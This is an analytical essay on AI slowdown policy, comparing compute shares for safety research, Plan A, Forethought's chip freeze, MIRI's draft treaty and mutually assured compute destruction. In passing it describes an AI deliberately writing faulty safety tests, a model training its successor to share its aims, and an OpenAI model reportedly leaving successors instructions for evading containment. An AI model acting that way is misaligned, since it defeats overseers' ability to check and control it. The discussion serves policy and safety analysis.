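At the usual share of compute for safety research, a company learns at a rate of 0.086 a month, which corresponds to the 8.3% monthly cut in later hazard used earlier. Halving the hazard then takes ln 2 / 0.086, or about 8 months. If the company puts all its compute into safety research, the expression in brackets becomes ½ + ½ × √20, or about 2.7, and halving the hazard takes about 2.9 months.

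| Share of compute for safety research | Speed of learning | Time to halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5× | 16 months |
| 5% | 1× | 8 months |
| 10% | 1.2× | 6.7 months |
| 25% | 1.6× | 5 months |
| 55% | 2.2× | 3.7 months |
| 100% | 2.7× | 2.9 months |

So a share twenty times as large produces less than three times as much learning. The 0.086 figure is based on judgement, and Gan says that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

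Total compute (K) appears in the equation for capabilities but not in the one for safety. If total compute doubles and the shares stay the same, capability grows about 1.4 times as fast (√2), while safety research doesn't speed up. This is an assumption built into the equations, so the model isn't evidence that compute helps capabilities more than safety.

Gan also tests a version in which the half of safety learning that uses compute grows with the square root of compute. Doubling total compute then makes safety research about 1.2 times as fast (½ + ½ × √2), which is still less than the 1.4 for capabilities because the other half of safety learning doesn't depend on compute. The next table compares these two versions with two simpler possibilities.

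| How safety research responds to compute | Speed of capability growth after doubling | Speed of safety research after doubling | Safety learning per step of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the share matters (Gan's main version) | 1.41× | 1× | 29% less |
| Half of it grows with the square root (Gan's variant) | 1.41× | 1.21× | 15% less |
| All of it grows with the square root | 1.41× | 1.41× | The same |
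| It grows in proportion to compute | 1.41× | 2× | 41% more |

People who think safety research lacks good ideas and experienced people will favour the upper rows, while those who expect AI systems to supply most of the ideas and labour have more reason to favour the lower rows. However, those systems would also speed up capabilities research.

The case for moving compute from capabilities to safety research is stronger than the case for adding compute, because safety's share is so small that even a small transfer makes a big difference to it. In Gan's main version, moving one percentage point cuts the capabilities share from 50% to 49% and slows capability growth by 1%. The same transfer raises the safety share from 5% to 6% and speeds up safety learning by nearly 5%.

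### What AI systems have done in safety research

There is a little evidence on whether AI systems can do safety research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%.

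The result suggests that some safety research could speed up greatly if companies ran more models. However, it covers only one problem and two people, and success was measured by a numerical score. Problems with such a score suit AI systems, which can try many ideas and keep whatever raises it. Attempts to find out whether a model is hiding its aims are much harder to score. Fist and colleagues warn that progress on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, may not carry over to messier ones.

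Capabilities research has many problems on which progress can be scored. In another long-running experiment, Anthropic's models sped up AI training significantly more than people did in the same amount of time. So the evidence that AI systems can do safety research doesn't show that they help safety more than capabilities.

People also have to check what the AI researchers find. A company soon notices if a method for speeding up training doesn't work, but a faulty safety test may pass a dangerous model without anyone noticing until the model does harm. An AI system with aims of its own might even produce such a test on purpose. The AI Futures Project worries about a related kind of sabotage, in which a model trains its successor to share its aims. Checking for this takes human time, which doesn't grow with the number of chips.

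### How much compute safety research gets now

AI companies publish little about how they divide their compute, though Anthropic is an exception. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work, according to Soni. For research done by AI itself, the share was 12%. The company called these figures conservative because it classified work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally.

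The higher figure for AI-run research might mean that safety work is easier to hand over to AI systems, or that Anthropic decided to hand over more of it. One week of data isn't enough to tell which. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it expects the figures to change if companies coordinate on slowing down. It also plans to have outside evaluators monitor such measurements.

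Safety probably gets less than 6% of Anthropic's total compute, because some of that compute serves customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites company accounts in which serving paying customers made up at most 27 to 38% of compute spending. If everything else counted as research, safety would get about 4% of the total, close to the 5% Gan assumes.

Proposed targets are much higher. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI had pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling superintelligent AI. A pledge worded this way covers a fixed amount, so its share of the total shrinks as the company's compute grows. If compute doubles every year, an amount that starts at 20% of the total falls to just over 1% after four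 years. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a company had kept such a pledge because, as Fist and colleagues point out, companies disclose only limited breakdowns of their compute or none at all.

### Who should give up compute

Giving safety research a larger share of compute means giving a smaller share to either customers or capabilities research. Gan compares the two options by how much each would harm customers. They get less service now if the compute comes from them, and they wait longer for better models if it comes from capabilities research. Slower capabilities research also delays the point at which the company finishes its most advanced model and can use the chips that developed it to serve customers.

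The answer depends on how many of those chips customers could use. On Gan's baseline assumptions, compute should come from customers if they could use more than about 63.5% of the total once development finished. Otherwise, it should come from capabilities research. Anthropic has said that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity, which suggests customers could use a lot more. But it also warns that it may be left with unsuitable equipment if its needs change.

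The next table shows both options when customers give up the same total value of service, about 2.1 months of what they would normally get during the 18 months of rapid development. The last row applies if customers could never use more than 45% of the compute. The 75% figure at full speed is again the AI Futures Project's judgement.

| Division of compute | Capabilities | Safety | Customers | Delay | Chance of catastrophe |
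|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | None | 75% |
| Safety takes compute from customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | None | 57.7% |
| Safety takes compute from capabilities | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 1.2 months | 54.8% |

The delays are short because of the square root and because compute keeps growing. A company that cut its capabilities share from 50% to 25% would finish in 22.1 months instead of the usual 18. Companies can therefore give safety research more compute with little delay to capabilities, but a regulator who wants a long delay has to cut capabilities research very deeply.

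Customers get a smaller share of Anthropic's compute than Gan assumes. In his model, a company that uses more than about 64% of its compute for capabilities research should take safety compute from that research, even if customers could use every chip that became free. According to the accounts he cites, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending goes to something other than serving paying customers, so he concludes that its safety compute should come from capabilities research. This counts all of that spending as research, so the real margin above 64% may be smaller.

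The timing of safety research also matters. When its compute is taken from customers, the best schedule Gan found gives safety more than a third of all compute at the start and reduces this to 5% by the time capability is halfway through its range. Customers lose no more than they would with a constant 14.8% share, but the chance of catastrophe is 51% instead of 57.7%. Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the later hazard, and customers lose less from an early cut because there is less compute and the models are worse. These figures assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25%, starting early lowers it to 14%.

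The AI Futures Project would rather have the extra time late, when more capable AI systems could do more of the safety research and moving too fast would be more dangerous. The two views differ mainly over how much more productive safety research becomes as models improve. In Gan's model, the balance between safety and customers would shift the other way only if a month of safety work became more than about 3.2 times as productive over the whole period, and even that might not be enough. A larger increase seems possible if AI systems take over most safety research.

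### Whether safety research needs more capable models

If safety research is useful only when researchers can study the most capable models, a pause removes much of the benefit of giving them compute. An opponent of pausing argued in 2023 that safety research had already been through something like a pause before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, because researchers had nothing resembling a general AI system to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran occasional small experiments, and most of the results had little to do with the models that companies later built. Training models on human ratings of their answers, which turned erratic language models into useful assistants, came after researchers had language models to work with.

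One of Plan A's authors, who favours a slowdown, similarly argues that if the world had spent years on safety research just before the invention of the transformer, researchers might have had to throw most of it away.

But a pause beginning now would leave researchers with much more to study than they had before 2020. Fist and colleagues point to security incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute as signs that companies already have trouble monitoring and controlling new models. In one, an OpenAI model reportedly left future models instructions for getting around the company's containment measures, although what the notes said is still unclear. Researchers can investigate behaviour like this without a more powerful model.

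It also matters how much safety knowledge will apply to later models. In one version of Gan's model, half of it becomes useless as AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts. Giving safety research 25% of compute and capabilities research about 8% still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47 percentage points in this version, compared with 59 in his main version. More than half of the knowledge could become useless if developers switched to a completely new kind of AI.

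The claim that safety work needs capable models is a good argument against a pause that comes very early or keeps safety researchers from using the best existing models. It is a weaker argument for continuing development at full speed, because each more capable model brings new dangers as well as new evidence, and researchers are still learning from the models they have.

### Minimum shares and reallocation

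The AI Futures Project's minimums of 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research would give safety at least five-sixths of research compute, compared with about 6% in Anthropic's sample week. Companies could also meet the safety requirement by donating compute to outside nonprofits.

Customers would get nearly twice the highest estimate of the share of compute they now get at Anthropic. If they couldn't use that much, some chips would be idle or companies would have to cut prices enough to raise demand.

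Gan tested a similar split of compute, with 25% for safety, 7.7% for capabilities and the rest for serving customers. In his scenario, development takes 30 months instead of 18. Safety research goes 1.6 times as fast throughout, which gives as much learning as 49 months at the usual share. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 16%.

The effect of the minimum shares depends mostly on how productive safety research is. If each month of safety work reduces the logarithm of the hazard by only a quarter as much as Gan assumes, the chance of catastrophe falls by 15 percentage points instead of 59. If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares raise the chance by 5 points, because the company spends longer with dangerous models.

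How compute is used during a pause can make a similar difference. In the main version, a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 55 percentage points if the capabilities compute moves to safety research, but by only 12 if all the compute goes to customers.

According to the AI Futures Project, fixed shares also slow development at the wrong time, because most of the delay comes while models are relatively weak. The group would prefer that governments limit the risk each company creates, because companies could then use safer designs or withdraw a misbehaving model instead of just going slower. But this requires assessors who can measure the risk reliably and a government that doesn't use the assessments to punish companies it dislikes. Auditors can more easily check how a company divides its compute.

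Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress propose shifting resources only if automated research becomes dangerous enough. The government would first identify the activities likely to create severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff away from those activities. The company could use them instead to serve customers and develop new applications, or to make AI safer and society better able to withstand its misuse.

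This proposal interferes less with companies than fixed shares would, and it has no effect if the danger never appears. But nobody has set the thresholds, and the authors leave open how best to divide the resources and whether the government should influence the division at all. They want companies to publish how much compute they use for each purpose, but they don't recommend a law requiring it. Without those figures, a government would struggle to tell whether its incentives had changed how companies divide their compute.

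They also suggest that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates AI, could subsidise compute for companies' safety teams. One advantage is that officials would need to judge only the projects that apply. But a company could take the subsidy and move some of its own safety compute to capabilities, so the government would also have to check total safety spending.

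### Telling safety research from capabilities research

All of these rules require someone to decide what counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects this to be very hard, because companies know much more about their work than regulators do and because most research is probably a mixture of safety and capabilities work. Training on human ratings, for example, made language models less likely to produce harmful answers but also much easier to use and sell.

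A rule would also change how companies classify work that serves both safety and capabilities. When Anthropic was reporting voluntarily, it counted work as capability work if it served both purposes equally. If the law required 25% for safety, a company would have a strong reason to count the same work as safety research.

The AI Futures Project proposes having auditors check whether the research has been published, which is much easier than checking its purpose. A company that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would pay for all of the research but have to share the results with its competitors.

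However, publishing everything might make the safety research worse. A company might refuse to use its best models and current code if the experiments would reveal how they worked. Researchers would then study older or simpler systems, which would be a serious problem if safety work needs capable models. The group therefore suggests letting companies withhold some things approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions, but the auditors would see the full records and make sure any capability improvement was published.

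The group would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that it would do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Anthropic's safety research already seems to get close to that share. Regulators would adjust the rules until the research improved safety without adding too much to capabilities, and only then raise the minimum towards 25%.

Even honest safety research would produce some capabilities progress. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety compute would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5% of total compute spent on capabilities research, so a nominal 5% capabilities share would act like 10%. On Gan's square-root assumption, capabilities research would then run at about 45% of its usual speed, instead of about 32%, at a given level of capability and total compute. A regulator could compensate by lowering the capabilities share further. Publishing the research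 doesn't prevent this leakage, and it makes the leaked methods available to everyone, including covert projects.

Alternatively, the group suggests that auditors could check inside each company that safety compute is used for safety, and estimate how much the company would gain by putting any capability discoveries into its best models. Regulators would raise or lower the required safety share accordingly. This would keep the methods private, but auditors would again have to judge research that the company understands better than they do.

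The same problem affects limits on using AI to do research. If companies could use only older models for AI research, they would want exceptions for safety work and might describe capabilities work as safety work to qualify. The AI Futures Project favors such exceptions but would drop them if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. It also suggests allowing AI systems to do safety research only with the compute reserved for published work, so that auditors wouldn't have to classify what AI systems did elsewhere.

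A government could avoid having to classify research as safety or capabilities by limiting all research compute, including what safety teams use. One of Plan A's authors guesses that a ten-year slowdown of this kind would give the world a 50% chance of a great future, compared with 20% without a slowdown and 95% under a well-run Plan A. The gap between 50% and 95% reflects other features of Plan A as well as its treatment of safety research.

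## Choosing whether chips, algorithms or neither may advance

If a slowdown lets AI improve at all, the improvement can come from more chips or from better methods. Suppose the United States and China agree to let effective compute grow a hundredfold over several years. They could allow 50 times as many chips and methods twice as efficient, or twice as many chips and methods 50 times as efficient. Either way, companies could train models of roughly equal capability.

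If the agreement fails and both governments remove all the new chips, developers keep a twofold gain from better methods in the first case and a fiftyfold gain in the second. If the chips stay, AI systems have far more hardware for AI research in the first case. A covert project would gain more in the second case. If it learned two-thirds of the improvement in methods (on a logarithmic scale), each of its chips would do the work of about 14 chips, compared with 1.6 in the first case.

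Plan A lets chips advance but holds algorithms back. Forethought suggests the reverse, and a draft treaty from MIRI restricts both. To compare these approaches, a government needs to know what would build up under each, what would leak, how much safety research would benefit, and how hard it would be to change course later.

### Plan A: more chips and slower methods

When the AI Futures Project released Plan A, its co-author Larsen said that AI should develop over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China set a ceiling on AI capabilities, and both raise it at the same rate. Existing companies still train the models, and people everywhere can use them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the most gifted humans. Large numbers of systems at that level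 then work on making stronger ones safe.

In the scenario, the countries in the agreement, called the Consortium, try to make companies improve AI mostly through larger training runs. Companies may look for better methods, but they have to publish what they find, and the Consortium decides which methods are too dangerous to use. It also prohibits the runaway process in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told Rodriguez and Cox that he wants progress every year, at a more regular pace.

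The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* limits what people may do with a model according to where it runs. AI systems that do AI research must stay in the research data centres, where companies run them under special controls. The data centres that serve customers may run only approved models, and must keep records when someone uses AI for dangerous work, such as making chip factory equipment or doing research relevant to engineered pandemics. Customers with more ordinary needs can use a service that keeps no records, but only with models behind the frontier.

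The main reason to let chips advance rather than algorithms is that governments can guard chips, whereas new algorithms would leak to covert projects unless researchers worked in sealed sites. This design would also help safety researchers more than the other two, because with more chips companies could keep AI reasoning readable despite the lost efficiency and run more AI systems as safety researchers.

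Under Plan A, the world accumulates both chips and publicly known methods that nobody may use. A ban on a published method works only while auditors can see what the chips are doing, and the longer the agreement lasts, the more banned methods companies could try once inspections end. Forethought worries that inspections might have to continue forever, though it suggests that trustworthy AI systems might enforce the ban.

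Having many chips also makes a surprise discovery more dangerous. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's discussion page pointed out that an easy breakthrough in methods would have a much larger effect under Plan A than in a world that had slowed chip growth instead. A defender of the plan replied in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that such breakthroughs have been rare and that Plan A doesn't obviously make them more likely, but that reply doesn't address how much damage one would do.

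Inspectors' work gets harder as the number of chips grows. To rule out a hidden project with 100,000 chips, they would have to account for about 99.5% of a world stock of 22 million. If the stock were a hundred times larger, they would have to account for 99.995%. But the same hidden project would then be a much smaller rival to the companies that obeyed the rules.

### Who decides which methods to allow

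Limiting methods is harder than counting chips because someone has to judge each method. A critic of the AI Futures Project calls Plan A only half a deal because it details how governments would see what every data centre is doing but gives no procedure for deciding what to permit. *Total research transparency would be nice* is much more favourable to the plan and says those decisions would be made mainly through openness. Each country would see the others' research, object to whatever worried it, and negotiate a ban. That would help governments notice dangerous work, but they would still need a way to settle disagreements about it.

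Another critic imagines an Indian company publishing a paper about a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use. India's regulator, which is known for leniency, approves it. Academics begin to feel that the model is smarter, although standard tests don't show it and the paper is too vague to reproduce. They write to the American regulator, which is also getting complaints about bias in a European model, the persuasiveness of a Brazilian one and the effect of an ocean data centre on fish.

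This seems like a realistic picture of slowing algorithmic progress. Most improvements are small, and a company can honestly describe many of them as something other than a capability gain. A regulator could catch every large training run and still miss a hundred of these improvements. The overall ceiling on capability would provide a second check, but only if tests could detect their combined effect.

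### Forethought: the same chips and better methods

Forethought's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better methods. If the agreement broke down, countries would race with roughly the hardware they had when it began. Better methods would still make the race faster, but companies would already be using them, so engineers would have had a chance to find faults in them one step at a time.

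The freeze on chips would itself slow progress on methods somewhat if researchers need growing amounts of compute for experiments. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, slower compute growth delays more demanding tasks for longer, so the freeze would hold back the most worrying capabilities more than others. One person who worked on the AI Futures Project's scenario for months prefers a version of Plan A like this, in which tight limits on the chip supply slow progress on methods without a ban, and thinks it might gain 15 to 30 years. However, AI systems may replace much of the missing compute, in which case regulators would have to limit methods directly and would face the same problem as with the Indian dataset.

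Forethought accepts that capability gained from chips is probably safer than capability gained from methods, because extra chips can make it possible to use readable reasoning, and it calls this "a big deal". It replies that people will eventually have to learn how to make unreadable models safe, so what matters is the help they will have when they do. Under Plan A, they would have very capable readable systems while the stock of chips kept growing. Under the alternative, their AI assistants would be weaker, but they could stop more easily if something went wrong.

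The freeze would also give China less reason to sign an agreement, because it would hold China's share of the world's compute at its pre-deal level of 8%. In the Plan A scenario, that share rises to 20% in 2040, while the American share falls from 80% to 35%. Forethought counts this shift as a disadvantage because it would put China in a stronger position if the agreement collapsed. One reason Astral Codex Ten gives for expecting China to accept Plan A is that China is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie.

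### How much would leak

Leaks matter more when progress comes from methods. If all progress came from methods and data, covert projects could use about 67% of it under full publication and 14% with sealed research sites, based on the estimates in the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*. A government that chose Forethought's design would therefore have a much stronger reason to keep research secret, and would lose much of the outside scrutiny that Plan A calls for.

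Forethought suggests reducing the leak through better security and, like Plan A, by favouring methods that need large clusters or particular hardware. Designing chips and software together is hard to combine with a freeze on chips, because companies couldn't build the specialised hardware. They could still tailor software to the large clusters they already have, and replace old chips if the rules allowed it.

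Better security also has drawbacks. RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, found that algorithmic insights can be stolen in many ways, most of which involve people, and that a core principle of defence is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. Stronger protection makes an organisation harder to run, which would give an ordinary company a reason to accept weaker protection. In a slowdown, some lost speed in capabilities research would be welcome, but the same barriers would also hinder safety researchers.

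### Which mistake is easier to correct

Forethought isn't sure which of the two designs is safer. Its argument for starting with methods is about option value, meaning the benefit of keeping choices open until more is known. The argument goes as follows:

1. The safer choice depends on several unknowns, such as whether governments can destroy a violator's chips quickly and whether they can eliminate covert projects.
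2. Governments will learn more about these over time.
3. If they start by freezing chips, they can switch later by building more.
4. If they start by adding chips, they can switch back only by destroying valuable data centres and factories, which they will be very reluctant to do.
5. They should therefore begin by freezing chips and letting methods advance.

The third step is true, but the switch would be slow, as Forethought acknowledges. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute takes about a year longer to build than the last. If OpenAI's compute kept growing at its recent pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. After a freeze, the delay might be longer because chip makers would also have to build the factories. A government that urgently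 needed larger, more readable models could wait years for them.

More seriously, the argument treats only chips as hard to remove. Suppose governments freeze chips for four years and let methods double in efficiency each year. They then find that nobody can tell whether the new models are safe, so they ban the riskiest methods and start building data centres. By then researchers have found methods 16 times as efficient as the old ones, and covert projects keep whatever has leaked. The governments have in effect moved to Plan A, but there are more banned methods than if they had chosen it at the start.

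Published methods are harder to reverse than a buildup of chips, because a government can destroy chips if it becomes willing to, but it can't take back a method once it is public. Forethought's argument is therefore weak if research is public, and strongest if methods stay secret or advance slowly enough that losing control of them does little harm. Plan A still has this problem because companies keep publishing some new methods under its rules, though it tries to keep the number small.

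To keep options open, governments may do better to start by letting neither chips nor algorithms advance. They could use the halt to test whether they can find hidden chips and disable data centres, which doesn't require more powerful AI. The Plan A scenario includes such a halt, lasting about six months in 2029. But a halt uses up political support and time, and governments would learn less about advanced models while it lasted.

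### MIRI's draft treaty: limits on both

The most detailed plan for a long halt is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a treaty led by the United States and China that might last for decades. People could keep using today's AI, but companies could not train more powerful general systems until researchers had learned how to do so safely.

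The draft, published in November 2025, uses two thresholds for the total computation in a training run. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is far below what companies already use. Both numbers are meant as examples.

Nobody could keep more than about 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and officials would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, to check whether companies were using them to run existing models or to train new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later reduce the need for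 visits.

By a rough calculation, someone working in secret with the legal limit of 16 chips would fall far short of the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations in a reasonable time. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run uses half of that, 16 chips would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year for three years, the same chips could match the result of a 10²⁴ run in less than two months.

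Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research. Their example is the transformer, which by one estimate cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery like it could weaken the treaty with little warning, and a completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that limits on chips would have no effect. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, had already concluded from his study of past innovations that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

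The treaty would ban research that advances frontier AI and research that could defeat the inspections, with exceptions for safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Officials would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Medium-sized training runs could use only methods on an approved list. If inspectors found a new method in one of these runs, that would be evidence that someone had broken the research ban.

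If the ban worked, few new methods would build up or leak. Chips could still accumulate, because the treaty mainly controls what people do with them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would allow a country that abandoned the treaty to move quickly. If governments also dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive treaty so that people could keep using existing models. A member of the AI Futures Project also argues that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter little under Plan A, but might give its owner a big advantage if the rest had been dismantled.

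Safety researchers would gain many years but no larger models to study or work with. How much they would lose without larger models depends on the kind of research they do. One critic of Plan A argues that compute is basically useless for the theoretical work he considers most promising, and that more compute helps the researchers he wants to slow down. Scher and colleagues think a very cautious developer might succeed in using AI systems to do safety research quickly, but they call this an irresponsible gamble. The first systems able to help might be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones might not be trustworthy or controllable.

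### Enforcement and liberty

The 2025 draft presents its treaty as technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warns that progress in AI would weaken it. It aims to halt AI development before anyone trains a model that could do much of AI research itself, because once such a model existed, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Companies have since begun to use AI systems for a good deal of their research. A treaty adopted now would probably need stricter checks than the draft on how customers and companies use models.

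The halt would also have to last. Astral Codex Ten points out that the Iran nuclear deal barely survived two years, and that the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before being suspended in 2023 and expiring in 2026. One Plan A author estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously weakens in its first ten years. If the risk were the same in each later decade, a thirty-year halt would have about a one in eight chance of surviving intact.

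The rules on chips are less intrusive than they may sound. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A's rules by arguing that they apply mostly to specialised chips costing around $40,000 each, which nobody has in a phone or laptop. Ordinary chips are a poor substitute because they communicate slowly and have too little memory. The largest successful training run spread across separate computers was only about 0.1% the size of a frontier run. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would likewise exempt nearly all private computers.

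Restricting research is a more serious intrusion because it limits what people may study and tell each other. The AI Futures Project objects that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, and that restricting speech is generally bad. But its members are open to limiting research if there is enough political support and a way to reduce the harm, and they think a long shutdown might be better than their own plan.

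Unrestricted research would threaten liberty in another way, because governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers to keep a chip limit effective. If methods improved threefold a year, governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit to five chips after one year and to less than one chip after three to maintain the same protection. So a government that wants a long halt may have to choose between policing a few thousand researchers and monitoring a great many computers, though a short halt might avoid both.

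The AI Futures Project's Plan A raises its own concerns about surveillance because governments would see so much of what happens in data centres. In an online debate about this, a defender of the plan claimed that every alternative except a shutdown would be worse, because the public would know less about how companies and governments were training their models. The same person said that Plan A would still work reasonably well if it let many more customers use AI without records being kept and dropped its ban on publishing model weights. Those changes would answer part of the objection, although no government can take back weights once they are published.

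### One person's estimates of the outcome

As mentioned earlier, one Plan A author personally estimates a 95% chance of a great future under a well-run Plan A, 50% under a uniform compute cap and 20% with no slowdown. These estimates don't cover the other two designs, because the uniform cap lacks both the exception for safety research that Forethought proposes and the research ban in MIRI's draft.

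The 95% also assumes that people carry out the plan well for ten years. If any slowdown has a 50% chance of failing, and failure leaves the world with the same 20% chance as no slowdown, the figure falls to about 58% for Plan A and 35% for the uniform cap.

A breakdown under Plan A might be worse than no slowdown, because there would be so many chips. Even if a breakdown left no chance of a great future, Plan A would still come out ahead, with about a 48% chance of one overall. It would fall behind the uniform cap only if its chance of failure were above about 63%. Forethought thinks a growing stock of chips makes failure more likely, so the dispute is partly about whether it could raise the risk that far. These figures follow from one person's guesses, and someone who gave a well-run Plan A a 60% chance of success would reach a different conclusion.

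### When each design is the better choice

The choice depends mostly on whether governments can remove chips, whether they can contain methods, and how long they can cooperate.

| Design | Chips | Methods | Safety research | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: chips grow, methods slow down | Governments can and would disable new chips quickly if the agreement failed | New methods would leak, but regulators can limit how many appear | Needs larger, readable models and a lot of AI labour | The agreement can last about ten years, and its members can agree on which methods to ban |
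| Forethought: chips stay fixed, methods advance slowly | Governments would not destroy chips once companies had built them | Companies can keep methods secret, or the methods work only on large clusters | Can learn to make efficient but less readable models safe | Collapse is fairly likely, and China would accept a freeze on chips |
| MIRI: limits on large training runs and research | Inspectors can find nearly all large groups of chips and see how people use them | Governments can enforce a research ban without monitoring the whole population | Needs many years of work more than it needs stronger models | Support is strong enough to last for decades, and governments act before AI can do most AI research |

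## Making new compute removable if an agreement fails

A plan that lets chips accumulate has to cover what happens to them if the agreement breaks down. One of Plan A's authors puts the chance of a breakdown or serious decline within ten years at about half. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* gives the authors' figure as roughly 48%. This estimate is a judgement, because there are no earlier AI treaties from which to calculate it. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 7% a year, and the deal would have nearly a one in five chance of failing in its first three years. Any means of removing chips would therefore have to work almost from the start.

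An agreement can fail for reasons that have little to do with its subject. Astral Codex Ten attributes the suspension of the last START treaty to tensions over Ukraine. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo suggests that a war over Taiwan could do the same to an AI agreement. One side might also stop letting the other see into its data centres, or continue dangerous research and ignore every complaint.

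Once an agreement has failed, neither side has much reason to give up chips that could help it win a race, so the two governments have to arrange the removal while they are still cooperating. An alternative is to rely on military strikes, but Kokotajlo thinks a Chinese missile attack on the American data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, could easily lead to a world war.

### How mutually assured compute destruction works

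Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, under which each side can destroy the other's new compute but must expect to lose its own if it does. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* describes this as a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI, by corrupting its training runs or, at the extreme, bombing its data centres. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* sets out the case for encouraging MAIM, which is that if no country can build superintelligence alone without being sabotaged, AI has to advance on terms that the major powers accept. Under Plan A, governments would build the new data centres to be easy to destroy, so they wouldn't have to improvise the sabotage.

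Under the arrangement, each country keeps a reserve, or "cold storage", equal to the compute it had before the deal. The threat of destruction doesn't apply to this reserve.

In the scenario, each country builds all its new data centres within its rival's reach. The United States builds in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds in Canada, next to the United States. American forces could not realistically defend a site in Mongolia against China. If the sites were farther from the rival, the two countries might fight over them, one side might successfully defend its own, or neither might bother to attack.

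New American chips would also stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Either country could then shut down the other's new chips without military force by withholding the codes, unless someone had found a way around them. Kokotajlo recommends using both methods. Some people told his group that politicians would distrust a technical mechanism, while others said that the United States would never build its data centres in Mongolia.

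If China sent troops to seize an American site, the staff would destroy the chips to stop China from getting them. The United States would then do the same to the Chinese sites, and both countries would fall back on their reserves.

The plan depends on countries agreeing to host the data centres. Kokotajlo thinks that a country with no AI industry, such as Mongolia, might accept in return for money, part ownership or the right to see what the data centres were doing. If Canada refused, another country could take its place. Friedman objects that the plan treats sovereign countries as convenient locations. Kokotajlo agrees that hosts would gain real power, since they could destroy the data centres themselves. He thinks disagreements about who gets to destroy what could plausibly make the deal fail.

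### What destruction does to the balance of compute

According to Forethought, the reserves maintain each country's pre-deal share of the world's compute. The table shows the effect in a world that starts with 100 units of compute and has 10,000 times as much by 2040, divided as in the Plan A scenario.

| | Before the deal | In 2040 | After destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80 | 350,000 | 80 |
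| China | 8 | 200,000 | 8 |
| Rest of the world | 12 | 450,000 | 12 |
| China's compute relative to America's | 10% | 57% | 10% |

Destroying the data centres would remove 99.99% of the world's compute and most of the extra speed of a restart. But it would also cut China's compute from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it. If the United States broke the agreement, China would probably do better in the race that followed by leaving everyone's data centres standing. Forethought considers this a serious weakness, because China's threat to destroy them is supposed to deter the United States from breaking the agreement.

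Under the same figures, the United States has the opposite incentive. By triggering the destruction, it could turn a lead of less than two to one into a lead of ten to one, and Chinese leaders would know this when they signed. Dividing the 100 protected units among countries in the proportions of 2040 could remove the problem, because destruction would then leave the ratios unchanged. But the United States would enter a race with 35 units instead of 80, and Friedman already thinks that Plan A's offer to China is likely to make the plan unacceptable in Washington.

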